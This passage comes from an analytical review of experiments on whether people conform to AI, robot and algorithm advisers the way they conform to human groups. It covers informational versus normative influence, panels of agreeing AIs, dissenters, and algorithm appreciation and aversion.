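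The human advantage may have been too small to detect here, since a gap of the same proportion as before would have been only about 0.04. If it did disappear, the most obvious reason is that participants could now see how accurate everyone was. Seeing that human doctors are not better at diagnosis should weaken a hunch that they are, but it gives people less reason to stop feeling obligated to human colleagues. The comparison between the two experiments is therefore limited evidence for perceived reliability over normative influence. Zhong and colleagues suggest instead that tracking the percentages left people with less attention for who was giving the advice, and their data cannot rule this out.

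### When the adviser outranks the participant

The medical task came from an earlier study of authority among humans. Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, had 40 students in Basel play assistant physicians. The previous diagnoses came from fellow assistants or from the medical director, and the researchers told the students that each of them was right two times out of three. When the symptom pointed to one disease and a single fellow assistant had diagnosed the other, 70 percent of choices followed the symptom, compared with 37.5 percent when the medical director had made that diagnosis.

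In their version of the model, the director's advice had a weight of 1.12 and a fellow assistant's had a weight of 0.85. These weights are not comparable with Zhong and colleagues' because the model forced the three weights to add up to 3. Schöbel and colleagues treat deference to rank as a form of normative influence. The effect is large for a title on a questionnaire, with no real director to please. A skeptic can again object that the students thought a director must be the better diagnostician, whatever the instructions said.

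Zhong and colleagues told participants nothing about the hierarchy, so the AI clinicians had no rank. The paper lists this as a limitation. The researchers could have described one of two equally accurate AIs as the hospital's official diagnostic system and tested whether participants gave its advice more weight. The low weight of 0.87 applies to an AI presented as just another opinion in the patient's file.

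### What people said aloud and what they wrote down

Comparing people's public and private answers is a more direct test, because public compliance should leave a gap between them and private acceptance should not. Venerina and colleagues were able to make this comparison in their experiment with 165 Russians. On each of 18 moral dilemmas, participants heard one AI's answer or the answers of four human confederates, gave their own answer aloud and then entered an answer on an individual form. (Two more confederates answered after them.)

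With the human majority, 56.15 percent of participants' spoken answers differed from their written ones, compared with 2.6 percent with an AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent with an AI that did not.

The figure for the human majority, 56.15 percent, is surprisingly high, well above the rate at which Asch's students agreed with the majority at all, sincerely or not. If it refers to all 18 dilemmas, the average participant contradicted their own spoken answer about ten times, although the group gave objectionable answers on only 12. The form asked for ratings from 1 to 5, and the paper does not define how far apart two answers had to be to count as different, so some of the contradictions may have been small. But the same people scored all three groups, and a loose definition would have raised the figures for the AIs too.

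The near-absence of a gap means something different for each AI. The AI that gave no reasons had little influence, so there was little insincere agreement to find. But Venerina and colleagues report that people conformed to the AI that gave reasons about as much as to the human majority. Its recorded voice added a sentence or two of moral argument, for example that whether an act is permissible depends on the intention behind it. If participants followed this AI aloud and still agreed with it on paper, the argument had probably persuaded them, which would be private acceptance and most likely informational influence.

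However, this depends on the study's confusing measure of conformity. Venerina and colleagues describe it as the average distance from the answers of a control group that heard nobody else's views, and they treat a smaller distance as more conformity. But the group and the AIs gave answers meant to oppose the control group's, so a person who stays close to the control group should be conforming less. The interpretation makes sense if the researchers in fact measured distance from the scripted answers. If they did measure distance from the control group, the order reverses, and the AI without reasons had the most influence. The comparison of spoken and written answers does not use this measure, so it is more dependable.

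### How it felt to disagree

The mood and workload questionnaires showed no difference between facing people and facing AIs, but the interviews mostly fit the idea that the two exerted different kinds of influence. One participant who had faced the human majority described disappointment "because I could not fit into the world". Another said that frustration may have led them to agree with the others. A participant who had feared social punishment also liked the sense of moving in the same direction as everyone else, and still regarded the decision as their own.

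When the AI gave no reasons, people who disagreed with it tended to look for an error. One wondered whether they had misunderstood the question, reread it and concluded that their own answer was more moral. Others decided that the developers had not finished training the system. One participant said, "I am unquestionably superior to AI." The person who reread the question treated the AI's answer as evidence and dropped it after judging it poor.

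Those who heard the AI's reasons described it more as a guide. One said that choosing would have been harder without it. Another thought the AI had hinted at the answer but still felt that they had made the decision alone, as though "there was no one beside me". Someone who feels alone with a decision is unlikely to be worrying about how others see them. But people who have been persuaded often underestimate how much someone else influenced them, so this feeling is weak evidence that they decided independently.

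### Why a missing gap does not rule out pressure

Participants in the human condition faced six confederates, while those in the AI conditions faced one AI. Asch's students rarely conformed to a single opponent, so one person on the video call might also have produced almost no gap between spoken and written answers. The experiment shows that a unanimous group exerts more pressure than a single AI, but not that a single person does.

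What the comparison between spoken and written answers can show also depends on who received each answer. In the human condition, the confederates heard the spoken answer but did not see the form, so participants could disagree with them privately in writing. In the AI conditions, the experimenters collected both answers, and the form hid the written answer only from the AI. The comparison could therefore detect a reluctance to contradict the AI openly. It could not detect a belief that the experimenters, who had put an AI into the study, expected people to listen to it, because that belief would have influenced the spoken and written answers alike.

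If the warehouse employee tells her supervisor that there are 50 boxes and then types 50 into the company's records, her two answers also match, but both are official. To find out what she thinks, somebody unconnected with the company would have to ask her. Similarly, image labelers could label the same pictures again, without suggestions, for a university with no link to their employer. Even anonymous answers may reflect some pressure because, as Schöbel and colleagues point out, people can feel the expectations of others they only imagine. Comparing public and private answers therefore reveals only the pressure that depends on an actual audience.

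### Following AI and wanting to belong

If people follow AI partly to gain acceptance, they should follow it more when they feel left out. Earlier experiments had found that exclusion can make people mimic others, cooperate and conform more. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, tested whether exclusion also makes people conform more to machines. They first asked 354 adults in South Korea how often others ignored or excluded them. Participants then judged eight pictures, estimating, for example, how many blue shapes a picture contained, how long a person's arm was or how fast-paced an artwork seemed.

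After each judgment, participants saw four opinions, rated how credible each was and then answered again. For about half of the participants, the opinions came with common Korean names and icons of people. The others saw exactly the same numbers under the names and logos of well-known AI services. The researchers calculated conformity from the distance between a participant's answers and the average of the four opinions, M:

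conformity = (|before − M| − |after − M|) / (|before − M| + |after − M|)

Suppose a participant first answers 3 on the ten-point scale, sees opinions that average 6.2 and changes the answer to 5. The answer's distance from the average falls from 3.2 to 1.2, so the conformity score is (3.2 − 1.2)/(3.2 + 1.2) = 0.45. The score is zero if the participant keeps the same answer and negative if the new answer is further from the average.

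Conformity was about 0.05 higher when the opinions came from AI, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how credible participants had found the opinions. This could be a sign of normative pressure from AI, beyond the effect of credibility. But a quick rating measures trust imperfectly, and any trust it misses would also show up as an unexplained effect of the label.

This result is the reverse of Zhong and colleagues' finding that human advice had more weight, and it creates a problem for their method. If extra weight for otherwise identical advice means normative influence, Lee and colleagues' participants felt more normative influence from AI than from people. Lee and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that people treated AI more as a source of information. They did not tell participants that the sources were equally accurate, so the two designs are not quite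 the same. The simplest explanation for both findings is that people give more weight to whichever adviser they think is better at the task. In further comparisons, AI had a clear advantage only when participants were counting shapes, which people expect a computer to do well. But this finding was exploratory, and the main test found no reliable difference in AI's advantage between objective and subjective tasks.

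People who reported more exclusion conformed less to AI. Each additional point on the exclusion scale went with a 0.07 drop in conformity, which is larger than the average difference in conformity between AI and human opinions. Exclusion was practically unrelated to conformity to humans. Loneliness, measured separately, showed the same pattern.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people agree with AI to feel accepted. Lee and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an AI offers no prospect of a relationship, so people who feel left out have no social reason to do it. This may depend on how the AI appears. *More Isn't Always Better* describes research in which several chatbot personas that shared participants' identities encouraged them to donate to others, apparently through a sense of belonging. People are much less likely to see an AI represented by a company logo as a member of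 their group.

Excluded participants did not conform more to humans either, although the theory most clearly predicts it there, and this weakens the study's central comparison. Lee and colleagues think that a name and an icon offered too little prospect of a real connection. If so, the experiment did not create a social motive to conform even to humans, and the lack of an effect with AI is weaker evidence that AI does not trigger that motive.

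The researchers also measured exclusion rather than inducing it. People who feel ignored may differ in other ways, such as being more suspicious of technology companies, and those differences could explain why they resisted the AI brands. An experiment that excluded some participants at random, as the ball-tossing game does, would avoid this problem. Lee and colleagues add that their design cannot clearly separate conformity from ordinary advice-taking.

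People can also feel pressure for reasons other than wanting to belong. The warehouse employee may have plenty of friends and still feel that correcting the official count is not her place. Liel and Zalmanson's theory concerns the authority she thinks the scanner's position gives it, and it makes no obvious prediction about lonely people. It might even predict that people who feel shut out of society care less about the tools society treats as legitimate.

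### Would an employer make the difference?

All three studies tested for an effect that social pressure often has, and mostly did not find it with AI. This counts against the view that disagreeing with a machine is uncomfortable in itself. If it were, the discomfort should have given the AI clinicians some extra weight, and people should not have found it so easy to call an AI a half-trained machine and carry on.

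These experiments are weaker evidence against Liel and Zalmanson's narrower claim, because they mostly left out the social and work-related structures that Liel and Zalmanson think give algorithms legitimacy. The AI clinicians had no position in the hospital. Venerina and colleagues introduced their AI as a system doing the same task as the participant. Lee and colleagues used the logos of commercial services. Participants who disagreed with the AI were not departing from a procedure or overruling a tool that a manager had chosen.

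*How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* found that a computer mainly influenced people inclined to comply with authority. This is some evidence that software has little social power of its own and gets most of it from the people who install it. The theory would predict what the 2026 studies found, because their AIs had almost no human authority behind them.

This reply is not fully convincing, because Liel and Zalmanson's workers did not have much of a workplace either. They labeled images alone for a requester they would never meet. Zhong and colleagues also recruited people from Mechanical Turk, paid them and supplied the AI's advice. If a requester's involvement were enough to give an AI authority, the AI clinicians in their study should have had some. Two differences might explain why they did not. Zhong and colleagues paid for accuracy, which reduced conformity in Franzen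 and Mader's version of Asch's experiment, and their AIs were characters in a story about a hospital. A worker who sees a suggestion beside the picture she is labeling has more reason to think it is part of the job.

How sure participants could be of their own answers may matter more. Zhong and colleagues' participants could not tell when an AI clinician was wrong, because the symptom pointed to the right answer only two times in three. Lee and colleagues' participants were often guessing at quantities in the hundreds. People who are unsure have good reason to use advice as information, and this can easily hide a little pressure. Liel and Zalmanson avoided this problem by using easy tasks. The moral dilemmas come closer to an easy task, since people had firm views about them, but even there an AI could offer an argument they had not considered. None of the three experiments included the case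 that most needs explaining, in which someone sees a bicycle and labels it a boat on an AI's advice.

In the online experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, people took less AI advice when a researcher could see them taking it. They would meet this researcher only for a minute or two on a video call. Those who expected the researcher to compare their use of the AI with the average took its answers 4.5 percentage points less often and were 55 percent more likely to say they felt uncomfortable about the call. Adding an employer to the experiment would therefore not necessarily make people follow the AI more.

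In that experiment, social discomfort was associated with less conformity to the AI. Participants seem to have thought relying on it would make a poor impression. A nurse whose hospital disciplines staff for ignoring its software would presumably expect the opposite. So the claim that workplaces create pressure to follow AI is incomplete without an account of what people believe their employer wants. Researchers would have to measure that belief before the task. Otherwise they could explain any result afterwards by assuming that workers who followed the AI thought their employer wanted agreement and that those who resisted it thought their employer wanted independence.

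## Groups of robots, panels of AIs and the effect of one dissenter

Venerina and colleagues tested a single AI, and in Asch's experiment even a single person had little influence. If machines can exert social pressure, it should be easiest to detect when several of them agree and a person has to contradict them all.

### Robots in Asch's experiment

Researchers first tested group pressure from machines with robots, which can sit at a table and answer aloud in turn, as Asch's confederates did. *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) recreated the line task with four small humanoid Nao robots and compared them with a group of people. The robots wore different outfits and spoke in recorded human voices. Adults conformed to the people but not detectably to the robots, whether the lines were easy or hard to tell apart. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid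 robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) reported the same contrast when people had to form the past tense of English verbs.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, ran the easy version of the line task with 60 adults in Plymouth, England. Twenty worked alone, 20 answered after three human confederates, and 20 answered after three Nao robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop. The experimenter made eye contact with each robot while explaining the task, and the robots sometimes looked at the participant after answering. As in Asch's experiment, the confederates or robots all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds.

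The human confederates made adults less accurate on those 12 rounds, and 83 percent of the adults' wrong answers matched the confederates'. The robots had no detectable effect. With 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but adults who faced robots were if anything slightly more accurate than those who worked alone.

Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a local school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots did worse on the 12 critical rounds but not on the other six, so the robots had not simply distracted them. On the critical rounds, 74 percent of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

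The 74 percent is the share of the children's errors that matched the robots' answer, not the share of children who conformed or how often they did so. Each round offered two wrong lines, so a child who made an ordinary mistake could easily have picked the robots' line by chance. If ordinary mistakes were split evenly between the two lines, they would account for 52 percent of the errors, half of them matching the robots. The other 48 percent would have come from following the robots.

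Vollmer and colleagues describe the children's conformity as normative because the right answer was obvious, but it was less obvious to children than to adults. Smithsonian Magazine reported that children working alone were right 87 percent of the time, while Asch's students were right more than 99 percent of the time when answering alone. A child who often makes mistakes has some reason to think that three robots that agree can see better than she can.

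The researchers also suggest that the children may have deferred because an adult experimenter had given the robots authority. They argue that this would still be social pressure, since robots usually belong to someone and can act as that person's proxy. Liel and Zalmanson explain the pressure of workplace software in a similar way. The robot experiment had no group of child confederates, so it cannot show whether children yield more to robots than to other children.

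### Robots and uncertain answers

Adults do follow groups of robots when they are unsure of the answer. In *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018), 30 people played a card game with three snowman-shaped robots, each 15 centimeters tall. In each round, players heard a word such as "irony" and chose which of six whimsical drawings fitted it best. Half of the players then saw how many participants had picked each card, without names, while the other half saw only the cards. Everyone could change their choice before learning the correct answer.

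In 6 of the 20 rounds, the robots all chose the same plausible card, which was always different from the player's. Players who saw this changed their answers 29 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who did not. The 29 percent is not far below the 37 percent in Asch's experiment, but Asch's students abandoned answers they could see were correct, while these players were guessing.

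Much of this looks like informational influence. When the word was "control", every player chose a drawing of a hand holding a tornado and kept that answer. Players also learned from experience. Those who had followed the robots did so again in the next critical round 55 percent of the time if the robots had been right, and 29 percent of the time if they had been wrong. Asked why they had changed their answers, 69 percent of the players who saw the robots' choices said that the robots seemed intelligent or that a group was more likely to be right, and none mentioned peer pressure.

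But when the questionnaire asked about pressure directly, these players reported more of it than the control group did, averaging 2.73 compared with 1.6 on a five-point scale. Those who reported more pressure also switched more often, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation comes from only 15 people, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.86. Players who remembered switching may also have concluded that they must have felt pressured.

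The researchers later separated informational from normative influence in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2021), a study of 63 people playing a subjective game with three robots. People conformed more when they had more information about the robots' answers. When they knew they were in the minority, they conformed more and reported more pressure. Again, people who reported more pressure conformed more often. The researchers concluded that robots can exert both kinds of influence.

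The reports of pressure support this conclusion better than the difference in conformity does. A player who learns that she is in the minority also learns that the others preferred a different card, which gives her a reason to doubt her own choice, so she might switch without caring what the robots think of her.

Uncertainty therefore explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. *More Isn't Always Better* reviews earlier work, including Hertz and Wiese's 2018 study of computer and robot groups. In simple perceptual tasks, people conform less to robots or on-screen characters than to humans. In uncertain tasks, such as judging emotions, robots have more informational influence. The brain-imaging study in which wrong answers from four computers increased errors also used a difficult task.

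Brandstetter's adults ignored the robots even when the lines were hard to tell apart, possibly because four robots were too few. In *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, Shiomi and Hagita (2019) gave 54 adults a line task in which the lengths differed by only one to three millimeters. Participants conformed more with six robots than with two or four, with no detectable difference between two and four. Asch had found that conformity to human majorities increased little beyond three people.

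Shiomi and Hagita did not have anyone do the task alone, so the experiment does not show how many of these errors people would have made anyway. It does show that the number of robots mattered. Yet people who faced six robots reported no more influence than people who faced two. They may not have noticed the influence or may have been unwilling to admit it.

### One robot among people

A workplace is more likely to have one machine among several people than one person among several robots. In *Adults still can't resist*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) therefore put a single robot in a mostly human group doing Asch's task. They found that adults conformed and concluded that a robot can contribute to normative pressure as a member of a group. This is consistent with Vollmer's result, because the people in the group also exert pressure.

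Qin and colleagues also had the robot break with the majority. When it gave the correct answer, participants conformed less and became more accurate. A robot can therefore serve as an ally like the one in Asch's experiment, although a human dissenter helped more.

When the robot gave a different wrong answer, participants conformed less to the majority but were no more accurate. The task has three possible answers, so participants who rejected both the majority's answer and the right one must have chosen the robot's. A small gain in accuracy could also have gone undetected. But in Asch's experiment, a human dissenter who was even more wrong than the majority reduced students' errors to 9 percent. Asch's dissenter seems to have made it easier for students to say what they saw, whereas the robot may only have given participants another wrong answer to follow.

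### Several chatbots with one opinion

Language models make it easy to surround someone with machines that agree. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, each with a name and a cartoon face. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. Everyone saw the same arguments in the same order, whether one agent presented them all or several took turns.

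When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved opinions an average of 0.51 points toward the agents' position on a six-point scale. With a single agent, opinions moved 0.16 points away from the agent's position. Five agents did not have a reliably greater effect than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents felt so coercive that some people resisted to protect their independence.

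More participants reported pressure to agree when there were more agents. In written answers, one person (3 percent) reported it with a single agent, four (12 percent) with three agents and six (20 percent) with five. One participant compared the group to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Another said that the host, an additional AI agent that ran the discussion, made them feel like the odd one out by emphasizing that the others all agreed. So some of the pressure may have come from the host's announcement.

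Participants also rated statements such as "I felt that I had to agree with the opinion of the agent(s)". On the first topic, the average rating was 3.13 out of 7 with one agent and 3.83 with five. On the second, the averages were 2.92 and 3.72. Ratings of informational influence did not differ detectably between one agent and five. Song and colleagues conclude that a group of AIs can exert normative pressure without seeming better informed than a single AI. They suggest that people may see several AIs as one system repeating itself.

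This is some of the best evidence that machines can create social pressure, because the arguments stayed the same, but it has two weaknesses. One of the items meant to measure informational influence asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and people could agree with that whatever the reason for the influence. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the others, and within that group, younger people tended to report more pressure. Age may explain part of the difference between five agents and one, but not why three agents shifted opinions more than one, since those two groups were about the same age.

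Participants reported the most pressure when they faced five agents, but opinions changed most clearly with three, which suggests that feeling pressured is different from being persuaded. Similarly, a worker who feels outnumbered by software may become more determined to keep her own answer.

### When a panel of AIs agrees

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing website and tested how they responded to panels of AIs on questions with right answers. Each participant read 50 profiles and predicted one of three things: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Participants answered, read the AIs' predictions and explanations one at a time, and then answered again.

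The AIs were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was right on 35 of the 50 profiles, or 70 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned their reasoning into ordinary sentences. Participants' first answers were right 64 percent of the time, only slightly less often than any one AI's.

In the main study, 260 participants saw one, three or five AIs. On two of the tasks, three AIs helped more than one did. On the income task, for example, participants' final accuracy was 73.7 percent with three AIs and 70.6 percent with one. Five AIs helped no more than three.

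Some of the three-AI panels were unanimous and others split two to one. The table shows what participants did when most or all of the AIs disagreed with their first answer.

| Task | Kept a correct answer against three AIs | Kept a correct answer against two of three | Corrected a wrong answer after three AIs disagreed | Corrected a wrong answer after two of three disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
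| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

On every task, participants were much more likely to keep a correct answer if one AI agreed with them. But a dissenting AI also made them less likely to correct a wrong answer. An employer who added a dissenting AI to every panel would make workers more likely to stick with their own answers, including the wrong ones.

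Every question had only two possible answers, so an AI that broke with the majority always sided with the participant. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people benefited from the dissenter's support or just from the break in unanimity. Asch and Qin could test this because their tasks had three possible answers.

In panels of five AIs, one dissenter had a less consistent effect. On the reoffending and dating tasks, participants switched to the majority's answer less often when the panel split four to one than when it was unanimous. On the income task, the difference was too small to rule out chance. When the panel split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. Tsuchiya and Baba think these close splits confused people.

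### How much pressure did the panels exert?

Participants reported little pressure. After the task, they rated on a scale from 0 to 6 whether they had felt any pressure from the AI or found it pushy. In the main study, the averages ranged from 1.10 to 1.59 and were about the same for panels as for a single AI.

Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people who felt more pressure switched more often. They had nine conditions, with one, three or five AIs for each of three tasks. The correlation was statistically significant only in the reoffending task with five AIs, where it was 0.42. This is weak evidence of normative pressure, because nine independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one significant result 37 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37) even if pressure and switching were unrelated.

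Participants answered the question only once, after 50 predictions. The panel may have agreed with them or been divided most of the time, so a few uncomfortable moments would hardly raise an overall rating. Some participants did describe such moments, including one who wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along." Others said they had used the majority as a guide to the right answer.

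### Why unanimity is also evidence

A person who cares only about being right should also find three AIs in agreement more convincing than two against one. If each AI is right 70 percent of the time and they make their mistakes independently, one AI's prediction makes its answer 7/3, or 2.33, times as likely as the alternative. Three in agreement make it (7/3)³, or 12.7, times as likely. When the panel splits two to one, the dissenter cancels out one of the others, so the majority's answer is only 2.33 times as likely.

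Suppose that a participant has an 80 percent chance of being right about a profile before she sees any advice, so her answer is four times as likely as the alternative. If all three AIs disagree with her, the odds favor them by 12.7 to 4, which gives them a 76 percent chance of being right. If only two disagree, the odds that those two are right are 2.33 to 4, or a 37 percent chance. She should switch in the first case and keep her answer in the second, even if she feels no pressure.

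The drop from 60 to 21 percent on the income task therefore does not measure pressure, because weighing the evidence sensibly would also produce a drop. It would also explain why participants corrected more of their own mistakes when the panel was unanimous. Participants gave way most on the income task, where they also tended to rate the AI as more intelligent.

Another complication is that the AIs in Tsuchiya and Baba's study agreed or disagreed depending on the profile, so the researchers did not choose which profiles got a unanimous panel. Three AIs are most likely to make the same mistake about someone whose profile is misleading, such as a well-educated manager who works long hours but earns little. A participant who guessed this person's income correctly may have been unsure and so more willing to change her answer. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing everyone the same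 profiles and randomly choosing whether one AI dissents.

### Three copies of one model

The calculation above assumed that the AIs make their mistakes independently. If all three were copies of one model and always gave the same answer, the second and third would add no information, and the three together would make an answer 2.33 times as likely as the alternative, just as one AI would. The participant who was 80 percent likely to be right should then keep her answer, because the AIs would have only a 37 percent chance of being right, not 76 percent.

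Similarly, suppose the warehouse employee counts 48 boxes and then sees 50 on her scanner, on a display by the shelf and on a computer in the office. If each figure came from a separate count, she would have good reason to count again. But if all three screens take their figure from one database, a single typing error could explain them all. Even then, she might find it harder to contradict three screens than one.

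Most panels fall somewhere in between. Tsuchiya and Baba chose decision trees that disagreed about individual profiles, but all of them were trained on the same 500 examples and probably shared some mistakes. Different companies' chatbots may also have been trained on much of the same text. A user who sees them agree usually cannot tell how strong the evidence from their agreement is.

This makes copies a useful way to test for pressure. Researchers could show participants either one AI or three copies of it, explain that the copies always give the same answer, and check that participants understood. If participants still gave up correct answers more often when they faced three copies, informational influence could not easily explain the difference. Song and colleagues came close to this test by dividing the same arguments among more agents, but they did not tell participants that the agents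 shared a source.

Copies of an AI also make it easy to mislead people. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could use many AIs to create an artificial majority, which would be much harder with human advisers. This would work on people who mistake the copies for independent sources, and perhaps also on people who know they are copies but dislike being outnumbered.

### Do faces and names add pressure?

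If pressure from machines depends on treating them as people, giving them human features should increase it. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this by giving another 88 participants panels of three AIs with names, photographs of human faces and a conversational style. A separate check confirmed that people found these advisers more human. Participants followed the advice about as often as those who had seen the plain panels, and they were no more accurate.

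Participants did not report reliably more pressure from the human-like panel either. On the income task, the average pressure rating was 1.03 for the human-like panel and 1.59 for the plain one. People who felt more pressure from the human-like panel there switched more often, with a correlation of 0.42, and one complained that an adviser named William was "a bit pushy". There was no such link on the other two tasks. Faces and names may affect a few people strongly, but the experiment gives little reason to think they increase conformity in general.

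*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from an experiment with 72 students at Heidelberg University in Germany. The students answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their views on six statements about economic policy. They answered everything again after seeing the responses of three bots. The instructions explicitly identified them as bots, but each had a nickname and a computer-generated photograph.

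For the factual questions, the researchers calculated a conformity score by subtracting one proportion from another:

conformity = (switches to the bots' answer ÷ chances to switch to it) − (switches away from the bots' answer ÷ chances to switch away)

A student who first disagreed with the bots on 15 questions and agreed on 5 might switch to their answer on 10 of the 15 and abandon it on 1 of the 5. Her conformity score would be 10/15 − 1/5 = 0.47, or 47 percent. The average score was 63.4 percent, and students who had done worse in the first round conformed more. Students earned money mainly for correct answers in the second round, so those who did not know an answer had good reason to adopt the bots' answer.

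The policy statements are more relevant to pressure because they have no correct answers. Students moved an average of 22.9 percent of the way toward the bots' position. Nobody answered twice without seeing the bots, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. For example, students may have hurried in the second round, when they had 10 seconds per question instead of 20. Drift toward the middle of the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because students moved about as far when the bots took a more extreme version of their own position, away from the middle, as when the bots opposed their views.

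The researchers argue that the bots' faces, nicknames and short delays before answering were enough to make students respond to them socially. When students later described the others in their group, 90 percent did not call them bots. But every student saw the same faces and nicknames, so the experiment cannot establish whether these features caused any of the conformity. To test this, the researchers would have needed to show some students the same answers from bots without faces or names, as Tsuchiya and Baba did with their plain panels.

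## Other explanations for following bad advice

A worker who labels a bicycle as a boat on an AI's advice may feel no pressure to conform. She may trust the AI to identify the object better than she can, she may not have looked at the picture, or she may want the AI to be blamed if the label is wrong. Researchers have studied trust and inattention much more thoroughly than the wish to shift blame.

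### Believing that the machine knows better

People who expect software to be right have a good reason to follow it, and people often expect more of software than of other people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess someone's weight from a photograph, see an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guess again. Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and the others read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

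The researchers measured how far each participant moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and then guesses 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45. On average, participants gave that weight to advice from the algorithm and a weight of 0.30 to advice from people, equivalent to moving from 143 to 149. Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when people predicted the chart positions of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. They call this preference for algorithmic advice "algorithm appreciation."

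Algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts also relied on algorithms less than other people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

A person's weight is hard to judge from a photograph, so these participants had good reason to want help. If people conform because they believe the algorithm is skilled, they should rely on it less as the task gets easier. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested this in three experiments with 1,500 people, who estimated how many people were in a photograph. The advice they received supposedly came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people.

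In the first experiment, participants gave advice about 0.11 more weight when it came from the algorithm, and the gap was about 0.04 wider for difficult photographs. In the second, where each participant received both kinds of advice, they gave the algorithm's advice detectably more weight on difficult photographs but not on easy ones. Logg and colleagues had found no link between reliance and how difficult people thought the task was, but everyone in that analysis judged the same photograph, so the task itself did not vary.

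The advantage on easy photographs in the first experiment doesn't explain why anyone would call a bicycle a boat. Even an easy photograph of a crowd calls for an estimate, and people can improve an estimate by taking advice. In the third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice twice as high as the true number. Participants could evidently tell that something was wrong, because they gave this bad advice less weight, and their reliance fell further for the algorithm's advice than for the crowd's.

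People also adjust their trust to what they believe about an adviser and about themselves. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) tested 100 people's memory of household scenes they had seen for either 30 seconds or two minutes. Participants received help from a supposed AI or a supposed human, and were told that the adviser was right either six or eight times out of ten. Every adviser was actually right half the time. People conformed more to advisers with the better reputation, and more when they had seen the scene for only 30 seconds. Both patterns were about the same for AI and human advisers.

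When participants compared each source with their own memory, they still rated the AI as more reliable than the equally accurate human. This illusion disappeared in a second experiment, in which each answer came with an estimate of how likely it was to be right. If workers follow an AI because they overestimate its skill, showing them how uncertain each suggestion is should reduce their conformity. It should help much less if they already know the suggestion is wrong.

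People may also follow bad advice out of a habit of compromise. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of recent research, describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on predicting demand. Participants tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, even when they knew something important that the algorithm did not. Suppose a warehouse employee counts 48 boxes and knows that two others left on a truck a minute ago. If her scanner shows 50 and she enters 49, she has compromised with a figure she had good reason to ignore. Telling people which information the algorithm used reduced the problem. This habit cannot explain the image-labeling results, because labels such as "bicycle" and "boat" cannot be averaged.

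### When people turn against an algorithm

People can lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people bet on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts, made 15 of their own, or did both, and saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

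The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it. The 741 people who saw both the model and a human make forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83 percent of them saw it do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a human's larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in the human.

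Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the algorithm aversion studies who had not seen any forecasts chose the model more often than the human. People can start with high expectations of software and then rely on it less after seeing it make mistakes.

The kind of task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for a personal approach. Otherwise, they prefer humans. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers found support for this in more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. In *The Type of Task Matters*, an experiment with 245 people, participants likewise conformed more to AI when counting dots and more to humans on moral questions, opinions and matters of taste.

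In another large review, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers. They concluded that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and often reflects how researchers study it. An average across so many uses of AI is weak evidence about how people regard AI for labeling photographs, a task most people would expect software to do well.

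By the same rule, people should resist an AI's reading of a facial expression, yet Zalmanson's workers conformed on that task as well.

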